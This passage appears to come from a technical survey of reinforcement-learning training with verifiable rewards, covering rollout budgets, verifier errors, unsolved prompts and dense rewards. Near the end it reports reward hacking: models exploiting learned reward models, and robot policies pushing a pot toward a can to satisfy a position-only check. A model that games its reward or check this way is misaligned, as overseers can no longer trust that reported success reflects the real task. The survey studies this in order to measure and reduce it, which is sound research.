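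Their sequential method, which trains on a small subset of each prompt's rollouts, half of them successes where possible, may give too much weight to prompts with low success rates. For a prompt with a 10% success rate, the subset raises the share of successes from 10% to 50%, which already supplies nearly all the extra weight the logarithm requires. The estimator in the paper's text also multiplies by 1/p, which gives this prompt about 4.6 times the weight it should have relative to a 50% prompt. The paper's pseudocode omits the 1/p factor, so anyone reusing the method should check which version their code implements.

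### Step size and regularisation

Larger groups put more rollouts into each update, which makes the update less noisy and allows a larger step. Cheng and colleagues found that a learning rate of one millionth worked well for 1,024 rollouts per step, then tested three learning rates for 8,192. Keeping the original rate slowed learning, and multiplying it by eight made training unstable. Multiplying it by √8, to about 2.8 millionths, worked best, and they used this square-root rule in all their main experiments.

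Discarding silent groups can change the step size even if the learning rate stays the same. Suppose 100 of 256 prompts produce mixed groups. If the trainer adds up the gradients and divides by 256, the silent groups dilute the update. If it divides by 100, the update is 2.56 times as large. This factor grows as the number of mixed groups falls. With 13 mixed groups out of 256, as at the worst point of Li and colleagues' run, it would be almost 20.

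Most trainers use an optimiser such as AdamW, which adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradient. Rescaling the gradient by a constant therefore has little effect, but a sudden change in the number of mixed groups still changes the size of the steps. Dividing the loss by a fixed number of prompts avoids this problem. A method that fills every batch with mixed groups, as DAPO does, should be compared with a baseline at several learning rates, since part of any gain may come from larger steps.

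A larger update does not necessarily teach the model more. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took prompts on which all eight answers were right and added two or three imaginary scores of zero to each group before calculating advantages. With two zeros, every right answer gets an advantage of +0.5, although the group contains no new information. The average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model rose slightly, from 28.9 with ordinary GRPO to 29.2 with two zeros and 30.7 with three. The average score of a four-billion-parameter model fell from 38.7 to 32.9 with two zeros and 35.9 with three.

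Silent groups can also let regularisation dominate the update. Besides the KL penalty for moving away from the reference copy, many trainers add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more next tokens. On very hard prompts most groups are silent, so these two terms supply the only gradient from most of the batch.

Cheng and colleagues found that an entropy bonus and a KL penalty together gave the best reward on their Easy set, where the model otherwise settles on a narrow range of answers too soon. On the Hard set, the two terms destabilised training. The entropy bonus alone could make the model's choices increasingly random and its answers much longer. Adding the KL penalty could delay the instability, but training was more stable and reached higher rewards with neither term. Applying the terms only to mixed groups helped, but less than removing them.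 Cheng and colleagues also recommend leaving out both terms when training on a mix of easy and hard problems.

A simultaneous rise in entropy and answer length is therefore a warning sign on hard data. Longer answers are also more likely to reach the length limit, which lowers the success rate and produces more silent groups. Plotting the sizes of the reward and regularisation gradients separately would show which one dominates the update.

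### When the rare success is wrong

Every calculation so far assumes that a reward of 1 means a right answer. Verifiers make mistakes, and on hard prompts even a very low rate of false acceptance can outnumber the real successes. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 0.5% of wrong ones. In 10,000 rollouts on one prompt, it accepts:

| True success rate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
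|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 25 | 99.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 45 | 96% |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 50 | 17% |

On the hardest prompt, only one accepted answer in six is right. The prompt's apparent success rate is therefore 0.6%, when the true rate is 0.1%, and this error distorts any rule that uses the estimate to allocate rollouts. A trainer who keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer will usually end up with a wrong one, and large groups, persistent sampling and 1/p weights all increase that answer's influence.

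False rejections are less harmful here because they only make successes scarcer. If the verifier rejects a fifth of right answers, a prompt with a 1% success rate needs an average of 125 rollouts to produce a reward instead of 100. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that strict answer matching makes such rejections common in mathematics. It uses a small language model to recheck answers that the rules reject. On very hard prompts, almost every rejected answer is wrong, so this second check could accept more wrong answers than right ones.

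The damage from false acceptances depends on whether they are random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarises a verifier by J, the rate at which it accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. When J is above zero, noise mostly slows learning without changing the final result, but when J is zero or below, more compute can't help. The verifier in the table always gives right answers a reward of 1 and has J = 0.995, which seems almost perfect. If its errors are random, any particular wrong answer is rewarded once in 200 attempts on average. Its average reward is therefore 0.005, slightly below the prompt's overall average of 0.006, so over many attempts training still makes that answer less likely.

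But real verifier errors often repeat. If the verifier always accepts one particular wrong answer, and the model gives that answer in 0.5% of its rollouts, J is the same at the start. The wrong answer gets the same advantage as the right one and appears five times as often, so training is likely to reinforce it faster. Even if the errors are random, a hard prompt may produce so few accepted answers during a run that the errors never average out.

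*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies repeated errors of this kind in programming tests. It cites an audit of two public benchmarks in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. The paper's own preregistered experiment compared training on a weak set of tests with training on a stricter one. After 400 steps, training on the stricter tests had an advantage of only 0.20 percentage points on new problems, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. A trainer can therefore tolerate some false acceptances in an ordinary mix of problems, but an average over a whole dataset is weak evidence about the prompts with the rarest successes.

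*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found clearer harm. It trained a four-billion-parameter model with deliberately flawed verifiers while an exact verifier scored the same rollouts in the background. Compared with training on exact rewards, using a verifier that accepted too many answers lowered the true reward in every repeated run, and the drop was statistically significant in most of them.

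*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) kept the rate of false acceptance constant and varied the number of prompts on which the same wrong answer was accepted. Training tended to make the answer less likely if it was accepted on only a few prompts, and more likely if it was accepted on many. When updates for different prompts push in similar directions, a wrong answer becomes more likely if the weighted share of its probability that falls on prompts where it is accepted exceeds the model's overall rate of reward. That rate is low when most prompts are hard, so a wrong answer could spread even if it is accepted on only a modest share of prompts.

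Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the rewards and answers available during training are generally not enough to identify wrong answers that the verifier accepts, because these look the same as right ones. They show that independent checks on some of the answers can supply the missing information, and can reduce accepted errors while increasing correct answers. *Rate or Fate?* adds that a KL penalty can prevent an extreme collapse but can't make a misleading verifier informative.

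Measuring the verifier's error rate directly takes a lot of work. For 90% of accepted answers to be right on a prompt with a 0.1% success rate, the verifier can accept at most about 0.011% of wrong answers. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing it on about 27,000 wrong answers and seeing it reject them all. Checking the accepted answers on prompts with rare successes takes much less work. If only one in six is right, a sample of five will almost certainly include a wrong one. Sixty checked answers without a mistake would show with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% are wrong.

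The same check can run before training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled solutions from the starting model and flagged those that passed the ordinary tests but failed a stricter set. During training, one can apply the stricter check only to lone successes, which are few enough to make this practical. Searching for identical accepted answers across unrelated prompts would help find the shared errors that *Wrong the Same Way* identifies as most likely to grow. Repeated acceptance by the original verifier is poor evidence that an answer is right, because a systematic error will pass every time.

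## Prompts the model has never solved

When the model has failed a prompt hundreds of times in a row, the trainer has to decide whether to keep sampling it. The prompt may be under-sampled, with a success rate that is low but high enough for more rollouts within the budget to find a success. Or it may be out of reach, with a success rate so close to zero that the budget can't cover enough rollouts to find one. In that case, the prompt needs different data or a better model before more rollouts will help.

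Failures alone can't prove that a prompt is out of reach, because K failures in a row only put an upper limit of roughly 3/K on its success rate. Which prompts count as out of reach therefore depends on how many rollouts the trainer can run.

### A success rate of one in a million

The diagnostic run by Li and colleagues visited each prompt about 14 times. For a run of that length, the last three columns of this table show the chance of at least one success on a prompt, assuming that its success rate stays the same throughout:

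| Success rate | Rollouts for a 90% chance of a success | 8 per visit | 128 per visit | 512 per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 68% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 11% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 1.1% | 16% | 51% |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Allocation makes a large difference for prompts with a success rate of one in 1,000, but almost none when the rate is one in a million. Allocation only divides the budget among prompts, and the whole budget is barely enough for one prompt that hard. If the trainer gave a single one-in-a-million prompt all 2,048,000 rollouts in the run, it would still have a 13% chance of never seeing a success. At that run's speed, each success would take about 680 hours on an A100 chip on average. Knapsack RL's fallback, which gives spare rollouts to prompts with no recorded success, could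 keep giving them to such a prompt until training ended.

If a model answers a prompt correctly about once in a million attempts, even a verifier that accepts one wrong answer in 100,000 would reward about ten wrong answers for every right one.

### Why repeated failures teach nothing

A model can have a low success rate even when a task has few possible answers. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a small game called ColorButton to show this in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*. The model presses one of two coloured buttons, then one of three, then one of three again, which gives 18 possible sequences. One sequence is the passcode and earns a reward of 1. The score comes only at the end, so a failure doesn't show which button was wrong.

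Before training, the model mostly chose green-blue-red or red-blue-green. With green-blue-red as the passcode, it succeeded 60% of the time, and GRPO with groups of 16 raised this to 100% within eight updates. With red-red-green as the passcode, groups of 256 contained no successes, and the success rate was still zero after eight updates.

Random guessing would succeed once in 18 attempts and would almost certainly find the passcode within 256. The model failed all 2,048 attempts in eight groups of 256, which puts its success rate on red-red-green below about 0.15%, less than a thirtieth of the rate for random guessing. A player who crossed off each failed sequence would need at most 18 attempts.

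With independent sampling, each rollout starts from the same prompt with no record of the others, so the model can try the same wrong sequence hundreds of times. Only an update could carry information from one step to the next, and a group in which every answer fails produces no reward-driven update. The next group therefore comes from essentially the same distribution. AERO's small penalty for failed answers would push the model away from sequences it had tried. That might be enough in a game with 18 possible sequences, but a mathematics problem has practically unlimited wrong answers.

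As Gou and colleagues point out, the two ColorButton runs differ in both passcode and group size, so they illustrate the problem but can't separate the effects of the two. They also don't show that GRPO would fail to learn red-red-green after a first success.

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, tested what happens when new attempts do have a record of earlier ones. They trained two Qwen3 base models on mathematics for 500 steps with groups of eight. When all eight rollouts failed, one version of the method sampled eight more from the same prompt. Another version, LTE, first added the wrong answers to the prompt as answers to avoid. If some rollouts had hit the length limit, it also asked the model to be concise. Any right answers then replaced failed ones in the group, with a correction for the different prompt that had produced them. These are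 the average scores on six benchmarks, where k is 4 or 16 depending on the benchmark:

| After eight failures | 4B model, pass@1 | 4B model, pass@k | 8B model, pass@1 | 8B model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further rollouts | 34.8 | 50.5 | 44.0 | 56.8 |
| Eight ordinary rollouts | 36.5 | 50.7 | 41.7 | 56.7 |
| Eight rollouts with hints | 39.6 | 55.6 | 49.0 | 66.8 |

The ordinary extra rollouts made little consistent difference. On the 4B model, the number of unsolved training prompts stopped falling after about 150 steps with or without those rollouts, but it kept falling with hints. Training with hints took longer, but LTE still led when Tang and colleagues stopped it at 400 steps to match GRPO's training time.

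This is evidence against adding a few rollouts, but weaker evidence against adding many. For a prompt with a 1% success rate, eight more rollouts raise the chance of a success only from 8% to 15%. Part of the benefit came from asking for shorter answers, since removing that request lowered the 8B model's pass@1 by 1.8 points. On some prompts that seemed unsolvable, the model had been running out of room to finish its answer. The method suits problems with short final answers, and Tang and colleagues expect programming and tool use to need summaries of the failed attempts instead.

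*LatentRevise* (2026) also works from failed rollouts, revising them through the model's internal representations. It reports that some revised rollouts reach correct answers that ordinary sampling had missed.

### Rewards that stay at zero

Several methods are meant to help when successes are rare, by scoring individual steps or encouraging more varied answers. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested three of them on a task that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had never solved. The model is given a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and must find the path from the centre to a particular endpoint. In the hard version, the centre has ten branches, each ten nodes long. Ordinary training used Dr. GRPO with groups of five answers.

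Every method learned an easier version with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%. On the hard version, every method stayed at zero:

- VinePPO scores a step by completing the answer several times from before and after it and comparing the success rates. If all the completions fail, both rates are zero and so is the step's score.
- Progress Rewards does the same but uses a different model, called a prover, to complete the answers. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that could solve the hard task about 65% and 85% of the time. About half or more of the steps then got nonzero scores, but the trained model still never solved the task and often ended up repeating characters.
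- Best-of-N fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one of several answers right. When nearly every answer fails, its formula gives failures very large negative weights, which also drove the model into repetition. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model kept training stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

VinePPO's step scores depend on complete successes, so they are all zero when the model never succeeds. The result for Progress Rewards is more surprising because its scores were nonzero. Prakash and Buvanesh think the provers were too different from the model being trained, but didn't isolate the cause. They also had to write their own versions of some methods because no official code was available.

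Rewarding partial progress can work if the reward doesn't depend on complete successes. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a family of programming puzzles that it had never solved. At first, the reward was the share of tests that each program passed. The rate of fully correct programs stayed below 1% during this warm-up, then rose suddenly. By the end, pass@k had improved by nearly 100 percentage points. The graph task had no comparable way to score partly correct answers.

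### Easier versions of the same task

The model learned to solve the hard graphs, which have ten branches of ten nodes, when half of the training examples were easier graphs with five branches of five nodes. The algorithm and the reward stayed the same. A model trained only on the easier graphs solved about 65% of the hard ones, so practice on related prompts alone raised the success rate from near zero to a level at which small groups of answers work well.

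Two other easy versions didn't help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer, which isn't enough when there are ten. With five branches of two nodes, it could look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. Average training reward levelled off near 0.5 both times, because the model solved the easy half of the prompts and none of the hard half. Mixing all three easy versions with the hard one worked, so a trainer who doesn't know which version will transfer can include several.

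Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that easier examples teach reusable skills, such as following a branch to its end and going back. The model then has to find the right combination of a few skills instead of the right sequence of thousands of tokens. But their evidence comes from one small model on an artificial task, and they leave open whether the result extends to mathematics or programming.

### Hard mathematics problems and partial solutions

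On mathematics, mixing in easy problems had the opposite effect. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. They then tried three ordinary ways of encouraging exploration.

An entropy bonus made few extra problems solvable, and entropy grew out of control. DAPO's looser limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability had much the same effect. Qu and colleagues explain that one update towards a rare success takes probability away from the model's preferred tokens without making the new ones likely, so the model's next answers become more random. Training directly for pass@k also failed, and larger values of k gave worse results. Such objectives can help when the model occasionally solves a problem, but pass@k for a problem can rise only if each answer becomes more likely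 to be correct.

Their own method, POPE, gives the model the beginning of a human-written solution. For each problem, it tries several prefixes and keeps the shortest one from which the model succeeds at least once. Training then uses equal numbers of prompts with and without the prefix. The model never trains on the human text itself, only on its own continuations, and the reward stays binary. These are the scores on the hard problems without any prefix, in percent:

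| Training data | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| Hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 |
| Hard and 256 easy problems | 8.2 | 23.8 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 | 25.1 |
| Hard problems with and without prefixes | 15.5 | 42.5 |
| The same, and 1,000 easy problems | 14.0 | 36.4 |

The first row shows that many of these problems were under-sampled. All had gone unsolved in 128 attempts, yet the original model solved 7.4% of them within 16 attempts when tested again. Labiad and colleagues also found successes when they retested such problems. Ordinary training on the hard problems alone, with eight rollouts per prompt, could reach 13.6% because an occasional success on a later visit was enough to start learning.

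Prefixes improved pass@16 the most, which suggests that they helped the model solve additional problems. Once the model has learned to finish a solution from partway through, it only has to reach a similar point by itself. Qu and colleagues tested this by telling the model not to repeat or revisit anything in the prefix. With this instruction, the model solved more problems when given the prefix but had a lower pass@32 without it, which supports the idea that revisiting the early steps helps the skill carry over.

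Fine-tuning the model on complete human solutions left pass@1 on the hard problems at 2.0% and lowered its score on AIME 2025 from 48% to 34%.

### When related prompts help

Qu and colleagues attribute the harm from easy problems to ray interference, a tendency for training to keep improving problems that already produce rewards while hindering progress on those that don't. When they trained on just one hard problem and one unrelated easy one, the hard problem took much longer to learn than when they trained on it alone. An easy problem with similar wording did less harm, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it sped up learning or slowed it down.

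Interference may not explain the whole drop from 13.6% to 2.2%. If the runs had the same number of steps, adding 1,000 easy problems would have left the 256 hard ones with about a fifth of the rollouts. In the IsoCompute experiments, replacing half of a hard set with easy problems reduced performance on the hard ones only slightly.

The graph and mathematics results are compatible if transfer depends on which skills the easy problems train. A five-by-five graph requires the same search as a ten-by-ten one, while an arbitrary easy algebra problem may share nothing with a hard geometry problem except the answer format. The starting points also differ. The hard graphs had never produced a reward, so adding easy graphs could not disrupt existing progress, whereas the model could already learn some of the mathematics problems without help.

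Transfer is therefore most likely when the model already solves the easier prompts some of the time, and when it can't solve them by a shortcut that fails on the hard ones. Easy prompts that don't meet these conditions may still improve the model on other problems. The run with 1,000 easy problems and no prefixes scored 61.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 49.6% for training on hard problems alone.

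### Extending ability or sharpening it

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The usual test is pass@k at a large k. If training only makes the model more reliable, pass@1 rises while pass@256 stays the same or falls. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025, and Cai and colleagues took it as their starting point in 2026.

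In Cai and colleagues' experiments with five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, but some individual results changed much more. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B rose from 23.3% to 36.7%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

Their own method raised the average by 9.8 points. It repeatedly sorts problems by how long the first success takes, fine-tunes the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, and then runs ordinary GRPO. After training, the models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the original models had failed in all 256 attempts. The total number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so about 38 others went from solved to unsolved. Some of the 226 would probably have been solved in another 256 attempts without any training. Because the method also uses a teacher's solutions, the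 gain is weak evidence about reinforcement learning alone.

The other evidence that training extends a model's abilities includes *ProRL*'s long training runs and the programming puzzles in *RL Grokking Recipe*. But pass@256 can't cleanly distinguish a new ability from a rare success that has become more common. A prompt with a success rate of one in 100,000 has a pass@256 of 0.3%, and if training raises the rate to 1%, its pass@256 becomes 92%. This looks like a new ability, although the original model would have found the answer in 100,000 attempts on average.

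For a rollout budget, the disagreement is mostly about when to sample hard prompts. If training mainly sharpens what the model can already do, the trainer should sample them early, before rare solutions become rarer. If skills transfer between prompts, it takes fewer samples to wait until training on other problems has raised the success rate. Neither view justifies ever larger groups on a prompt whose success rate stays at zero. In the clearest cases of training extending what a model can solve, the first rewards came from teacher solutions, partial credit, prefixes or easier tasks.

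### When to stop, retry or change the data

A trainer can start by reading some of the failed rollouts. If most of them hit the length limit, the trainer should raise the limit or ask for shorter answers before sampling more. If most of them give the same answer, the answer key may be wrong. If the key is right, the model is probably stuck as it was in ColorButton, and sampling with a hint that lists the wrong answer is a better use of rollouts than sampling without one.

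For the remaining prompts, the trainer can decide the most rollouts a first success is worth, and stop sampling a prompt after about three times that many failures. That number has to be modest. Li and colleagues' run with ordinary GRPO ended with 3,793 unsolved prompts, and sampling each of them 300 times would take 1.14 million rollouts, more than half the run's total. Sampling each 100 times would take 19%.

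These steps turn that into a rule for a run of similar size:

1. Stop after about 100 failures, spread over several visits. This leaves a 95% upper limit of about 3% on the success rate.
2. Set the prompt aside and spend its rollouts on prompts that are producing mixed groups.
3. Retry it with 32 rollouts after the model has improved on similar prompts. One such retry for all 3,793 prompts would take about 6% of the run's budget.
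4. If two retries fail, change the data. A prompt whose success rate had risen to 5% would fail both only 4% of the time.

Retrying matters because the first cut-off excludes some prompts the model can occasionally solve. If the model has a 1% success rate on a prompt, it has a 37% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row. None of these studies tested the thresholds together, so a trainer with a larger budget or fewer hard prompts could reasonably raise them.

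One way to change the data is to add easier prompts that require the same steps, then check whether the success rate on the hard prompt rises. If a reference solution exists, the trainer can also give the model longer and longer prefixes of it to see how far the model is from solving the prompt. If the model succeeds from a short prefix, the prompt is a good candidate for guided training. If it fails even with most of the solution provided, the trainer should check the answer key and the verifier, and remove the prompt if both are correct.

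## Extra rollouts compared with denser rewards

The main alternative to sampling more answers is to score them in more detail. Three studies from 2026 let us compare the two approaches, and they mostly find that a denser reward helps less as the number of answers per prompt grows. They provide weaker evidence about which approach needs less compute, because most of them don't compare the two at equal compute.

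### Information per rollout

Information theory limits how much a trainer can learn from one binary reward. If a rollout succeeds with probability p, its reward carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits

The result of a rollout, success or failure, provides at most 1 bit of information on average, which happens at a 50% success rate. The average falls to 0.29 bits at 5%, 0.08 at 1% and 0.011 at 0.1%. Collecting one bit therefore takes about 12 rollouts on a prompt with a 1% success rate and about 88 at 0.1%. Most of this information comes from the successes. At a 1% success rate, a success provides 6.6 bits and a failure only 0.014, because failure was already likely.

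A reward that scores each step can carry much more information than one that scores only the final answer. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each one right 63% of the time, and any wrong step makes the attempt fail. The model then succeeds about 1% of the time. If a scorer identifies the first wrong step, each rollout carries about 2.5 bits, roughly 30 times as much as the final mark alone. A group of eight rollouts would almost always contain different scores, and so provide a learning signal, because eight attempts rarely first go wrong at the same step.

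But bits measure only how much the scores vary. A random score for each rollout would also carry many bits and make every group look informative, even though it would contain no information about the task. Two of the studies below used random scores as a control, and both found that they can produce some of the gain.

### An all-or-nothing reward on long tasks

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a binary reward is enough for long tasks if groups are large. They trained Qwen3-14B with a method called CANOPY on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model writes and runs Python code to operate simulated applications over dozens of turns. An episode earns a reward of 1 only if it passes all the task's tests. Training ran for 90 steps, each with 32 rollouts for each of 90 tasks, for a total of 259,200 episodes. An average episode had 42.5 turns and about 11,000 tokens.

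To find out which choices mattered, they retrained the model from scratch several times, changing one setting each time. Three of the changes bear on sampling and rewards:

| Change | Success on held-out tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | |
| Reward is the share of tests passed | 77.7% | −1.8 |
| Hardest training tasks left out | 73.5% | −6.0 |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | 63.1% | −16.4 |

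Partial credit did not help with groups of 32 and may have hurt slightly. Pu and colleagues treat the 1.8-point difference as only suggestive, because they ran each version once and the evaluation alone adds an error of about half a point to each score.

Judging by the training logs, partial credit probably added little because groups in which every rollout failed had almost disappeared after about ten steps of the main run. Late in training, most groups that gave no learning signal consisted entirely of successful rollouts, which partial credit also scores equally.

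The 16.4-point loss with groups of eight is harder to interpret because that version trained on only a quarter as many episodes, so the loss combines the effects of smaller groups and less data. Pu and colleagues call a comparison at equal compute the most important open check on their central claim. They also tried partial credit only with groups of 32, so the experiments don't show how much of the 16.4 points it would recover for someone who can run only eight rollouts per task.

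Pu and colleagues show that the hardest tasks are useful with groups of 32, whereas LOOP, an earlier method for AppWorld, dropped these tasks because they seemed to harm training. Pu and colleagues blame small groups, in which rollouts on hard tasks usually all get the same score. This explanation is incomplete, because LOOP rewarded the share of tests passed, so its failed rollouts could get different scores. One could test the explanation directly by leaving out the hardest tasks while training with groups of eight.

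CANOPY's public leaderboard rank is much weaker evidence about rewards than these retraining experiments. In February 2026 it led with 86.9%, compared with 72.6% for LOOP and 66.2% for SALT, a method that assigns credit to individual steps. But LOOP and SALT trained Qwen2.5-32B, an earlier-generation model. CANOPY's entry also allowed 100 turns per task instead of the 50 used in training, and raising the limit had increased the average score from 79.5% to 83.2%.

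The reliability of the test environment can matter more than the reward. Pu and colleagues' runs stalled near 47% before they fixed faults in their server, and comparable runs reached 73–74% afterwards.

They also applied the same principles to software repair, with groups of 16. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. Failed attempts scored 0 if they produced a usable patch and −0.2 if they didn't, so the reward wasn't strictly binary, and a group of failures could still produce a gradient if only some of them produced a usable patch.

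### Denser rewards help less in larger groups

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, tested a denser reward at several group sizes. They trained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, using four simulated tasks such as lifting a pot. The reward is

reward = success + 0.2 × quality

where success is 0 or 1 and quality lies between 0 and 1. By default, quality depends on the strongest force applied to any object other than the target. Every success scores at least 1 and every failure at most 0.2, so a clean failure can never outrank a clumsy success.

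With groups of eight, training with this reward needed 22–56% fewer rollouts to match ordinary GRPO's best average success rate. Reading contact forces from the simulator added 0.04% to the running time, and having a vision-language model judge the contacts added 4.8%. These are averages over five training runs per setting, so the savings are among the better-supported ones for the denser rewards discussed here.

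Deng and colleagues compared groups of 8, 16 and 32 while keeping the total at 512 rollouts per update. The quality score helped most with groups of 8 and less with groups of 16. With groups of 32, the two rewards gave nearly identical results.

The coverage formula gives a plausible reason. If a trainer discards silent groups and the success rate is 10%, groups of eight require generating 1.76 times as many rollouts as the trainer uses, groups of 16 require 1.23 times as many, and groups of 32 only 1.04 times as many. At 32, the quality score therefore has almost no silent groups left to make useful. But larger groups don't find more successes per rollout, and Deng and colleagues don't say whether a binary reward with groups of 32 does as well as the quality reward with groups of eight, which is the choice a trainer would face.

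Another of their results fits this explanation poorly. Applying the quality score to every group gave nearly twice the success rate of applying it only to silent groups. If the score helped only in silent groups, restricting it to them should have worked about as well. If it also helps by ranking rollouts within mixed groups, some benefit should remain with groups of 32.

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, found a similar pattern in mathematics. Their method uses a second model to rank the answers in each group and adds a small bonus for a high rank, while keeping right answers above wrong ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks:

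| Group size | Ordinary GRPO | With ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.1 | 54.5 |
| 8 | 54.3 | 55.3 |
| 16 | 55.4 | 55.4 |

Ordinary GRPO catches up when groups have 16 answers, but the evidence is weak. The ranking should help most with groups of four, where silent groups are most common, yet its gain there is smaller than with groups of eight. Niu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so differences of a point or less could be due to chance.

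If the scores are right, ranking may still reach them in fewer GPU-hours than larger groups would. On A100 chips, 100 training steps took 72.8 GPU-hours with ordinary rewards and 79.1 with the ranking model. Assuming that these figures are for the default group size of eight and that doubling the group doubles the time, groups of 16 would take about 146 GPU-hours to reach the score that ranking reaches in 79. This comparison excludes the compute needed to build the ranking model, which has seven billion parameters and was trained on 25,000 examples. Preparing those examples also required an existing reward model and, where that model contradicted the known answers, a stronger language model.

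The random control casts doubt on how much the ranking contributes. Averaged over four benchmarks, ordinary GRPO scored 36.3 and the ranking model 38.0. Ranking answers at random, but still placing right answers above wrong ones, scored 37.5, about 70% of the gain. The method's limits on advantages may explain this. Right answers can get at most a tiny negative advantage, and wrong answers at most a tiny positive one. When all eight answers in a group are right, training therefore reinforces the high-ranked ones and barely penalises the rest, even if the ranks are random. When all eight are wrong, it mostly pushes the model away from them.

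In experiments by Deng and colleagues, random scores also cut the rollouts needed on one task by 24–33% at two settings, compared with 41–48% for real quality scores. On another task, no run with random scores reached the target. Researchers should therefore attribute the gain from a denser reward to its content only if it beats both a random reward and a binary one.

### Process rewards, teachers and self-distillation

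Process rewards score the steps of a solution. Some come from a model trained on labelled steps, which requires people or a stronger model to mark many solutions. VinePPO needs no such labels because it scores steps using extra completions of the same answer.

Those completions take a lot of compute. To score one answer at ten points, with eight completions from each, the model must write 80 continuations. If these average half the length of a full answer, they use as many tokens as 40 extra rollouts, which would be enough to raise the group from eight rollouts to 48. Using the tokens on completions instead gives individual steps more precise credit.

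Feedback from a teacher is denser still. The model writes an answer and learns to match a stronger model's next-token probabilities at every position. In the pilot study by Dong and colleagues, the copy trained this way scored higher than the original after both had the same reinforcement learning, which is some evidence that the method helps. But it requires access to a stronger model's probabilities, and running that model takes compute too.

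Self-distillation uses the model as its own teacher. *Search-E1* alternates it with ordinary GRPO, for a model that answers questions with a search tool:

1. After a round of GRPO, the model answers each question from that round five more times.
2. For each question with a right answer, the trainer picks the successful attempt with the fewest searches.
3. A frozen copy of the model sees the list of search queries from that attempt. It doesn't see the search results or the final answer.
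4. The model being trained answers the question again without the list, and learns to match the frozen copy's probabilities at each token.

The copy gives better guidance than the model being trained only because it is given a list of queries that worked. The list omits the results and the answer, because a copy that had them would encourage the model to answer without searching.

Self-distillation extracts more training signal from each success, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare successes, because the trainer still has to find one by sampling. If none of the sampled answers to a question is right, there is no list of queries, so the question gets no token-level feedback. The first step also requires five extra answers, as many as a whole GRPO group in the same experiments.

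The paper's comparison with other search methods gives a rough idea of what step-level supervision adds. These are averages over seven question-answering benchmarks:

| Method | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Best method using only final outcomes | 41.4% | 46.0% |
| Best method with step-level supervision | 43.0% | 47.9% |
| Search-E1 | 44.0% | 48.2% |

Step-level supervision beats outcome rewards by less than two points. Outcome-only methods for the 3B model score from 31.2% to 41.4%, so other training details seem to matter much more. Most of the competing methods' scores come from their own publications, with different limits on the number of searches, and the comparison doesn't equalise compute.

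Denser rewards can also encourage the wrong behaviour. DeepSeek found that models exploited its learned reward models. Pu and colleagues give this problem as a reason to reward only complete success, which they say leaves no proxy for the model to optimise instead. But a binary check can itself be a proxy. In one of Deng and colleagues' tasks, the robot should lift a can and place it beside a pot, but the program checks only the objects' final positions, and some models learned to push the pot towards the can.

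The share of successes that used this trick ranged from 0.7% to 7.0% across five runs with the binary reward, and from 0.6% to 1.3% with the quality score, which penalises hitting the pot. It reached 20% with RL-ZVP, which scores silent groups by how uncertain the model was. Adding detail to the reward reduced the cheating with the quality score, which is related to doing the task properly, and increased it with RL-ZVP's uncertainty score, which is not.

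### Branching within an episode

A binary reward gives every turn of an episode the same credit, so a good search query in a failed attempt gets the same negative advantage as the mistake that followed it. *TRACE* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets feedback on individual turns without a process reward by returning to a point partway through an episode and letting the model continue from there again. If the original attempt failed and the new one succeeds, the later turns must explain the difference, because both attempts share the earlier ones.

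TRACE divides its budget in two stages. In the first, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters predicts the success rate of every candidate prompt. The trainer then gives each prompt either no rollouts or at least two, choosing the numbers that maximise the expected number of mixed groups.

The second stage starts as soon as a prompt's rollouts finish. The same small model predicts the chance of success from each turn that the rollouts reached, and the trainer assigns new continuations to the turns where the outcome is most likely to change. For a failed rollout, if the predicted chance of success from a given turn is v, then k continuations have value

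1 − (1−v)ᵏ

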